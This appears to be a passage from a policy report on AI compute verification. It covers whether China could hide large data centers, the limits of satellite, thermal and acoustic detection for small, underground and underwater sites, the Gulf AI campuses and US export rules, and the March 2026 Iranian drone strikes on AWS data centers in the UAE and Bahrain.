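The official total also suggests that most of the compute is in ordinary use. The government's figure for the end of 2025 is only about 200,000 H100-equivalents below the 1.8 million estimated by counting chips. If the authorities were concealing a million H100-equivalents and leaving them out of the published total, the difference should be much larger. This argument depends on the accuracy of the official figure, which may include planned capacity or double counting.

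Still, the chip counts are too imprecise to exclude a hidden project of moderate size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. A project with 100,000 would use 3% of the 3.4 million, far less than the margin of error. Smuggled chips would make it easier to hide because the newest Nvidia models need the least power for the same computing power. The site would need about 85 MW of IT power with the chips in Colossus 2, compared with about 200 MW with Huawei's 910C.

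A secret equivalent of Colossus 2 is much less likely. It would need 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or 43% of the late 2026 estimate of China's total compute. Taking that many chips from companies would be hard to hide from their employees. DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint, but US export controls would cause a shortage anyway, so this isn't evidence of a secret project.

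Koopmanschap and Barten suggest a looser limit on the largest hidden cluster, at a rough maximum of a million AI chips. They expect that about this many would remain unaccounted for worldwide after analysts had traced the rest to their owners. But a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place, so a company could send some of its declared chips to an undeclared site without changing the number unaccounted for.

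### The claim about Beijing's military complex

China's military is building a command center southwest of Beijing. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* puts it at 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and says military experts expect it to replace an older command center in the Western Hills. Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council and editor of the China-Russia Report, argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it might also house a secret campus for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

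Webster gives several reasons. The site is large and heavily guarded, its official purpose would explain the secrecy, and there are signs of underground construction. A nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. Training is also easier when all the chips are in one place.

These reasons show only that the complex might suit a data center. Many Chinese military sites are large and guarded, and an underground command center is a simpler explanation for the digging. Webster's size comparison is also wrong. He describes Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, known as Hyperion, as about 92 acres, but it started with 2,250. The Beijing complex is smaller than Hyperion but still big enough for a major data center.

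The lake would not hide much heat either. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would produce at least 200 MW of heat. Over a square kilometre of water, that is 200 watts per square metre, roughly as much as the average sunshine in Beijing. The water would stay noticeably warm in winter, when the lakes around it freeze, and even free thermal satellite images could probably show the difference.

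Webster acknowledges that the evidence is thin. He found no public sign of large-scale AI computing at the complex, and he calls his check for data center equipment preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of a secret programme. That is true, so finding nothing shouldn't count for or against his theory. Finding a power supply of several hundred megawatts would make the theory more credible, because offices and communications equipment should need far less.

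## Small, buried and underwater sites: where detection weakens

Anyone trying to find China's unlocated chips would have to search whole regions, because they would have no address to check. Such a search can miss data centers that are small, underground or underwater. The main public evidence on how size affects detection comes from a 2025 test by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to pick out data centers in satellite images.

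Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data center in the sample above 10 MW. It missed all four below that, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

The test is too small to establish a precise threshold. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might work well at 5 MW or fail at 9. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of sites above 10 MW, and a perfect score means little if there were only a few. Suppose there were 20. A program that misses 14% of large sites would still find all 20 about once in every 20 tests:

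0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the same reasoning, the program could have missed all four smaller sites by bad luck even if it normally found almost half of such sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten give no false alarm rate either, which may matter more in a search of a whole region. If a region has 100,000 large buildings, 20 of them data centers, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the others, an analyst has to check about 1,000 false alarms to find the 20 real sites.

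Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and that more effort or the better tools of intelligence agencies might reveal smaller sites.

### Why the visible signs fade

A detection threshold near 10 MW is plausible because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers usually make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW site has about 10,000 H100-equivalents, at one kilowatt each, and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building therefore looks out of place.

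| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing distinctive about it from outside. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the exterior.

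Searching for smaller sites also means checking more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The range for sites above 10 MW is probably too low because it omits many Chinese sites.

The argument about cooling towers applies less well to some newer AI data centers, such as Abilene and Colossus 2, which rely on air-cooled chillers. A 10 MW site would need only six to eight chillers of the size analysts counted at Colossus 2 in 2025. A large hospital could have several similar units, so 10 MW may be too low a detection threshold for air-cooled sites.

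### How small 10 MW is

One building at Abilene has ten times the IT power of a 10 MW site, Horinger has 17 times, and Colossus 2 has about 125 times. The leading campuses are therefore far above the range in which Clymer's program failed. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has less than 1% of the compute of Colossus 2.

How much compute fits within 10 MW depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site in New York State with 16 MW of IT power and about 20,000 H100-equivalents, or 12,500 per 10 MW. With the Huawei chips at Horinger, 10 MW would support only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

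It is also rising. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the performance of AI chips per watt grows about 1.6 times a year. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW site could hold about ten times as much compute as today:

10,000 × 1.6⁵ ≈ 105,000 H100-equivalents

Developers may also need less compute for the same result as their algorithms improve, so a site too small to matter now may matter in a few years without becoming any easier to detect.

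Scher and Thiergart add that the size of a single building may become less important, because developers can train one model across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. They doubt that observers could reliably find a site of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, if a government wanted to hide it. They therefore recommend monitoring chips from the factory onwards, as well as looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to produce the world's AI chips, while hundreds or thousands of data centers are large enough to hold a significant number of them.

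### China's underwater data centers

In an underwater data center, servers run inside sealed capsules on the seabed. Seawater carries away the heat, and a cable from the shore supplies electricity and data. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft tested a capsule off Orkney, Scotland, that held 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024.

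*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists underwater sites among those that would be hard to find using satellite images and public information. The most detailed analysis of the risk is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, by Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser. They found only one company running underwater data centers commercially, the Chinese firm Highlander.

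Highlander's site off Hainan, an island province in southern China, is tiny by the standards of AI campuses. The company installed its first commercial capsule in 2023 and a second in February 2025, about 35 metres below the surface. The two hold about 800 servers. Highlander has not disclosed which chips they contain, and their power use is unclear. It eventually wants 100 capsules with a combined two exaflops, or 2,000 petaflops. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the finished project would have:

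2,000 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 2,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 0.14% of the compute of Colossus 2.

The company's Shanghai site, which is only partly submerged, began operating in May 2026 at 2.3 MW of a planned 24 MW. It gets most of its power from an offshore wind farm. The 192 racks in the first phase average about 12 kW each, which is close to the 10 kW of an ordinary rack and far below the 100 kW or more of a modern Nvidia AI rack. Many of them may therefore hold ordinary servers or be partly empty.

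Both projects are public and commercial, so they provide little evidence of how well a government could hide one. Teague and colleagues therefore considered a hypothetical underwater site with 100,000 H100s. It would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 capsules, even if each had a capacity of 2 MW, which is higher than that of any independently verified capsule.

They concluded that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be very hard. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 would have an interruption every half hour:

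3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

Many common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning network parts by hand. With current designs, nobody can do that until a ship lifts the capsule out of the water. The low failure rate in Microsoft's test was for ordinary servers without GPUs, so it may not apply to AI servers. The dry nitrogen inside the capsule may have protected the servers from corrosion, but it would not prevent most faults in optical links.

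### What sensors can detect at sea

Teague and colleagues examined four kinds of sensor. Two might detect an underwater data center while it is running, and the other two are useful mainly when ships are installing or servicing it.

| Sensor | What it might detect | When it is most useful | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal | Warmer water at the surface | During operation | Works only in shallow or calm water |
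| Acoustic | Hum from electrical equipment | During operation | Needs to be fairly close, and other equipment makes the same sound |
| Optical satellite | Shipyards, barges and cable ships | During construction and repairs | Cannot see equipment 30 metres down |
| Radar satellite | Ships, even at night or through cloud | During construction and repairs | Cannot see submerged equipment |

Thermal cameras measure the sea's surface temperature, so they can detect a capsule only if its warm water reaches the surface before mixing with the surrounding water. In most open coastal water, Teague and colleagues expect the warming to be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Researchers have traced warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface in one place.

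Underwater sites warm the surface more in calm water, such as lakes and sheltered bays. Teague and colleagues calculate that a 150 MW site in a lake would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the upper layer mixes.

Sound travels farther than heat. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could pick up a large site from 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 km from its coast, so a foreign observer would usually have to enter those waters to listen. The US Navy's long-range listening network would help little because it relies on a layer of deep water that carries sound over great distances, and Highlander's capsules are in shallow water.

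An observer who heard the hum could not tell what was making it, because ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. An offshore wind turbine is probably louder than the whole hypothetical data center. To confirm what was on the seabed, the observer would need to survey it with sonar, most likely from a small underwater vehicle, and the host country could detect the survey too.

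Optical and radar satellites have a better chance of detecting an underwater site before it starts running. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large site would need. The hulls require specialised shipyards, of which there may be 20 to 30. Analysts already use satellite images to follow work in shipyards and radar to find ships that have switched off their tracking transponders.

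Cable laying is the most revealing stage, but it exposes an underwater site only if somebody is watching at the time. A country that laid its cables before an agreement began would avoid that exposure, though frequent repairs would keep bringing ships back. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is a possible way to evade an agreement, but a less likely one than a site on land or underground, where technicians can reach the equipment.

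### Underground sites

Much less has been published on detecting underground data centers. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, but doubt that these methods can distinguish a data center from other underground structures. At the military complex near Beijing, for example, signs of digging do not show what the space is for.

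Sensors can also detect running equipment by its noise, its electromagnetic emissions, or the vibrations from its fans and compressors. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't search a country. Vibrations could reveal activity that no camera can see, though the signal may be too weak to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how large an underground site must be for these sensors to find it.

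An underground site still has to get rid of its heat, and rock conducts heat poorly. If the air in a tunnel is 20°C warmer than the surrounding rock, each square metre of wall absorbs only about 10 watts on average during the first year. For a 100 MW site, the walls would need an area of:

100,000,000 ÷ 10 = 10 million square metres, or 10 square kilometres

No realistic tunnel system has that much wall for one data center, so nearly all the heat would have to leave in air or water. The servers would also need as much electricity as they would above ground. Satellite images may therefore show vents, cooling equipment or power lines even if the computing halls are hidden. These signs would be easier to find at a 100 MW site than at a 5 MW one, and other underground facilities have some of them too.

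### Evidence from suppliers and people

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal even if the building were hard to see, because people would still have to supply, build and run it.

If the owner used Huawei's 910C, it would need about 132,000 chips, or nearly 15% of all those that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimates. With the chips in Colossus 2 it would need only about 85 MW of IT power, which at $38 billion per gigawatt would cost:

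0.085 × $38 billion ≈ $3.2 billion

Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for spending on this scale and for purchases of chips and other components. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes using customs data to track the parts that large computing sites need. Suppliers of cooling and electrical equipment may also have useful records, because data centers contain many specialised parts besides chips.

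Construction alone would involve many people. Abilene, an 824 MW campus, had more than 6,400 workers on site each day. If the workforce scales with power, an 85 MW site would need about 660.

More people would know about the AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centers. Anyone working on a secret project could reveal it deliberately, or by accident in an interview. Foreign intelligence agencies could also recruit these workers or intercept their messages. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

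A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose 500 people know about a project and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is:

0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

With only 100 people, it is 61%. The calculation assumes that each person acts independently, which is unlikely if a government selects loyal staff, watches them closely and punishes leaks. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how reliable this kind of evidence is. They also expect automation to reduce the number of people involved in AI development, although some people would still have to build and maintain the data centers.

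Human sources can make other methods more effective. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images only a supplement, since a determined government could evade them. But evading them would usually cost more and involve more people, any of whom might talk. For an underwater site, a government might have to rely on one of the few companies that have built them.

### Whether a large site could still stay hidden

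The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocates an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and argues that large secret projects would be hard to hide under it. Its proposal would combine supplier audits, satellite images, power analysis, inspections and whistleblower reports. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on cooperation that does not exist today. Without an agreement, a foreign government has no right to inspect a suspicious building in China or see its supplier's accounts.

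If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, more than half of the compute smuggled into China left no public trace. Even when investigators learn that a chip has disappeared, they may not find out where it went.

Using several methods improves the chances of detection. If satellite images, supplier records and human sources each had an independent 50% chance of revealing a site, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

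1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

The detection methods may fail together, because the same government may control the site, the suppliers and the staff. The real chance of detection could then be much closer to 50%.

Chip ownership records are also incomplete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to a particular company. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. A site with 132,000 Huawei chips would need only 12% of those chips.

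A hidden site of this size therefore remains possible. Koopmanschap and Barten call active concealment under-investigated and don't estimate its probability. Clymer's test can't provide an estimate either, because finding ordinary data centers in satellite images is a different task from finding one that a government is trying to hide.

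## The Gulf: American AI chips hosted in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Companies have built only a small part of the AI compute they have announced for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, whereas in China analysts are looking for compute that nobody has announced. The table shows how far the main Gulf projects had got by early December 2026.

| Project | Announced capacity | State of construction |
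|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | Two buildings for 200 MW finished, now in testing |
| Khazna, Ajman | 100 MW | Almost ready |
| Centix Global AI, Al Ain | 200 MW | Framework agreement only |
| Humain and DataVolt, Neom | 360 MW or 1.5 GW | Work begun on the first 100 MW |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Seeking a contractor in October |

The plans add up to about 6.9 GW, using the larger figure for Neom. The finished and nearly finished buildings have room for about 300 MW, or 4% of that.

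### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The US and UAE presidents attended the unveiling of the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion.

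The two finished buildings are the first fifth of Stargate UAE. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they are entering commissioning, the tests before regular use. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that the first phase would start operating before the end of the year, so any delay is small so far.

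If the 200 MW is IT power and the buildings get the same chips as Abilene, which need about 0.81 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they will have:

200,000 kW ÷ 0.81 ≈ 247,000 H100-equivalents

That would be three times as much compute as Huawei's campus in Horinger and a quarter as much as Abilene. But the developers may be counting facility power rather than IT power. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $30 billion would pay for 0.79 GW, which is close to the IT power of a 1 GW site with a peak PUE of 1.3. If the developers are counting facility power, the two buildings would have about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

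### Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up the AI company Humain in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). In the first quarter of 2026, all the data centers in the kingdom, most of them presumably for ordinary computing, had a combined capacity of 467 MW, compared with 824 MW at Abilene alone.

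The planned size of Humain's site at Neom, on the Red Sea coast, is unclear. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) gives a total of 1.5 GW, while Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives 360 MW, perhaps for the first stages only. The site will start operating in the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to use up to 50 MW. The Riyadh project is further behind, since Humain was still inviting bids for the construction contract in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

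Humain is arranging power long before it has the chips to use it. In November it signed loans totaling $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Up to $373 million will pay for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW of future IT capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The other $293 million is for GPUs that would use about 25 MW. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, or about $650 million for 25 MW, so the $293 million would cover less than half of the equipment.

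A larger order may follow. Humain plans to add up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 GPUs, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026. If each GPU is at least as fast as the chips at Abilene, together they will provide at least 68,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger has now.

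### How satellite images checked a claim at Ajman

Most of these dates and capacities come from the developers. To test how far such statements can be trusted, the Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna Data Centers' press releases with eight satellite images, taken from May 2024 to November 2025, of the company's 100 MW site in Ajman, which has 20 data halls. Khazna is a G42 company and is also building the Abu Dhabi campus.

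Khazna's first claim was accurate. On 15 October 2024 the company said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern side. Later images show that the steel was not completed in those 18 days either. In late May and June, builders were still covering the foundation layer with what look like concrete slabs. The steel frame was only nearing completion on 22 August, when the eastern end still had exposed foundations. By 13 November the roof was well advanced.

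The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", such as steel that a factory had made but not delivered. Even so, anyone who took the press release at face value would have thought the building was at least four months further along than it was.

The opening date also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025 it was giving December 2026 for an "initial project phase", which is at least 15 months later and might not include all 20 halls. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counting from the October 2024 announcement, the site would normally open between April 2026 and April 2027, so the original date was unrealistic but December 2026 is within the usual range. Khazna seems close to meeting the later date. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj,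 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the company was about to deliver the site.

This kind of check works best during construction, when the foundations and frame are still visible. Substations can be hard to inspect in the UAE, as in China, because operators may put them indoors, in the UAE's case to protect them from the heat.

### Export permission and its conditions

Advanced American chips can be hosted in the Gulf only if the US government allows their export. In November 2025 the Commerce Department decided to allow sales to the UAE. In July 2026 its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, a favoured category that includes NATO countries and other allies. The UAE is the group's only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items,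 AI chips* (2026). Saudi Arabia is not in the group.

The UAE government and approved companies can now import AI chips without a licence. The exemption applies only if the US has approved both the recipient and every end user, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). G42 and Core42 are the only approved Emirati companies, and their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the US renews it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. American companies operating in the country, including Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences either.

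The short approval gives Washington leverage. G42 has finished buildings for only 200 MW of Stargate UAE's 1 GW, so it will need most of the chips after April 2027. The US could refuse to send more, although it would struggle to recover chips that had already arrived. Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates sees outside capital and possible American control as ways for G42 to keep its access to chips. He thinks Humain is seeking investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

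In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. It also committed to protecting sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

The US tightened its rules on data centers' customers in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply significant compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that these include companies based outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese. Data centers have to check who owns their customers, and the US may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion, so the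 UAE could lose what it gained in July.

Licences are a poor guide to how many chips the UAE has, because approved companies no longer need them. There is no reliable public count of the chips that have reached either country.

### The Gulf's share of American compute

There is no sound public estimate of how much American-controlled AI compute is in the Gulf, but a rough calculation suggests that the share is small. The world has about 34 million H100-equivalents, by the estimate used earlier for China, and Epoch AI puts the share that five big American companies own at 71%:

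34 million × 0.71 ≈ 24 million

If the two Abu Dhabi buildings were full, they would hold 247,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of the world total. Because that total is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.8%. Amazon and other American cloud companies may also have AI chips elsewhere in the Gulf, but probably not enough to raise the region's share much.

The later phases would matter far more. A 5 GW campus with today's chips would have about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of what those five companies own now. But the American total would also be much larger by the time anyone could finish the campus.

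### Why the compute went there

Cheap energy, plentiful money and a strategic location drew technology companies to the Gulf, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could consume a quarter as much power as the UAE currently uses, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). This implies that the UAE currently uses about 20 GW, and the country would probably have to build new power plants to supply the campus.

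Capital probably mattered more than cheap power, which saves little compared with the cost of the chips. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund alone has about $900 billion. Gulf money also helps pay for data centers in the United States, which gives American companies and officials a reason to agree to projects in the Gulf.

State backing should make it easier to get permission to build. Sheikh Tahnoun is a senior official and controls G42, so the Abu Dhabi campus is unlikely to be held up by a planning commission, as Amazon's project in Wilmington, Ohio, was. But the first phase has not been unusually fast. Its two buildings, with 200 MW of capacity, were built almost 19 months after the unveiling and are not yet in regular use. At Abilene, Crusoe took about 18 months to get two buildings of the same capacity running. The war may have slowed the work in Abu Dhabi, and easy permission could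 help more with the later phases.

Bringing advanced chips to the Gulf required a change in American policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. That same month, Trump visited the UAE and the two governments unveiled the campus.

### The arguments for and against

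The US government is the main advocate of hosting American chips in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* justifies the July decision by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including in the war against Iran. The Commerce Department also cited Emirati investment in the United States, which it valued at more than $1 trillion. The deal on China adds a strategic reason, because the UAE gives up a rival supplier and comes to depend on American technology. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, who has a commercial interest in Stargate UAE because Oracle is a partner in it, emphasises the benefits to the host. He predicts that the project will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models.

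The main argument against hosting American chips in the Gulf is the danger of attack, which became harder to dismiss after Iran struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, said that doubling down on the Middle East might mean "missile defense on data centers". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects such attacks to become more common as AI grows in importance. He also expects them outside the Middle East, so the danger is partly a reason to protect data centers everywhere. In the remarks Kahn quotes, neither says that American companies should leave the region.

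The region's communications are exposed too. Seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. A training run could continue if the cables failed, but a data center serving customers on other continents might lose its connection to many of those customers.

Export conditions can limit who uses the chips but do not protect them from missiles. The Commerce Department eased its controls only four months after the Amazon strikes, so it evidently did not consider the danger decisive. That judgement is defensible while Abu Dhabi hosts perhaps 1% of American compute, as it does today, but it would be harder to defend for a 5 GW campus.

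### What the war changed

The war has changed the design of the Abu Dhabi project more than its goals. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them, The Straits Times reported in September. The original plan was for a single campus of 26 square kilometres, but four of the sources said the project will now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

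Officials are also considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Sources said the redesign included air defences, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. In April, Iran's armed forces had named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video with a map of its supposed location, which was not public at the time.

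The first phase is going ahead at its original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. That is consistent with the reported changes if they mostly affect later phases. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

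Elsewhere, there is little sign that investors have pulled out. Humain says it is on schedule despite the war. Amazon's cloud project in Saudi Arabia was still due to launch in 2026 (Combs, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, 2026). In December the Emirati company Centix Global AI signed the agreement for its campus in Al Ain (MEED, *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain*, 2026). These statements come from companies that want customers and investors, and such statements can be very optimistic, as the Ajman case shows.

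Humain is also turning to outside investors. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal cites pressure on the Public Investment Fund's companies to draw less money from the state, so the war is not the obvious cause.

There is little public evidence about insurance. Ordinary property policies usually exclude damage from war, so owners who want protection need separate cover. Suppose it cost 1% of a site's value each year. For a site with 1 GW of IT power, worth $38 billion, the premium would be:

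$38 billion × 0.01 = $380 million a year

Electricity for a site of that size costs about $480 million a year at the illustrative American price used earlier. Even if power in the Gulf cost half as much, the $240 million saving would not cover the premium.

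## March 2026: Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Its drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS data center in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

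### The first two days

On 1 March Amazon reported that "objects" had struck one of its UAE data centers, "creating sparks and fire". CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East* puts the report at around 7:30 a.m. US Eastern time (4:30 p.m. in the UAE). Firefighters cut the building's power, including generator power, while they put out the fire.

At 10:46 a.m. local time the next day, 2 March, Amazon reported a power failure at a separate group of its data centers in the UAE, according to TahawulTech's *AWS says recovery ‘many hours away’ after power disruption hits ME-CENTRAL-1*. Amazon had first posted about the trouble in Bahrain about 50 minutes earlier, at 05:56 UTC (8:56 a.m. in Bahrain), according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a log of Amazon's status posts. Many outlets date all three strikes to 1 March, probably because Amazon's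 posts use US west coast time, and it was still the evening of 1 March there.

Amazon first described the failures as a "localized power issue". It confirmed the drone strikes only in the early hours of 3 March, Gulf time, nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, according to The Stack. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that fire suppression caused water damage in some places. It did not say how many servers it lost or whether any employees were hurt.

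### Which services failed

AWS groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, so a fire in one zone should not affect the others. The UAE region has three zones, and the attack put zones 2 and 3 out of action. Existing servers in zone 1 kept running, but customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region.

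The failures affected EC2 (virtual servers), S3 (file storage) and DynamoDB (a database). Many other Amazon services depend on these three. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attacks disrupted about 60 services. CRN counted about 80 affected services on the morning of 2 March, but Amazon classed only about ten of them as "disrupted" and the rest as "degraded" or "impacted".

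Tom's Hardware lists customers that reported problems, including the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the data company Snowflake, and three large banks: Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) says the disruption to banking, payments and ride-hailing lasted more than 24 hours.

The effects stayed mostly within the Gulf. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier AWS software failures, which caused outages around the world. Unlike a fire, which damages only what is near it, a software fault can spread through every region that runs the same code.

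### Why the other zones could not take over

Amazon keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. When a bank records a payment, for example, its database may wait for another zone to store a copy before confirming the transaction. A round trip through fibre takes about 1 millisecond to a zone 100 km away and about 50 milliseconds to Europe, some 5,000 km away.

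This design works well against accidents, because separate buildings rarely catch fire or flood at the same time. But in a war, an attacker who can reach one zone can probably reach the others.

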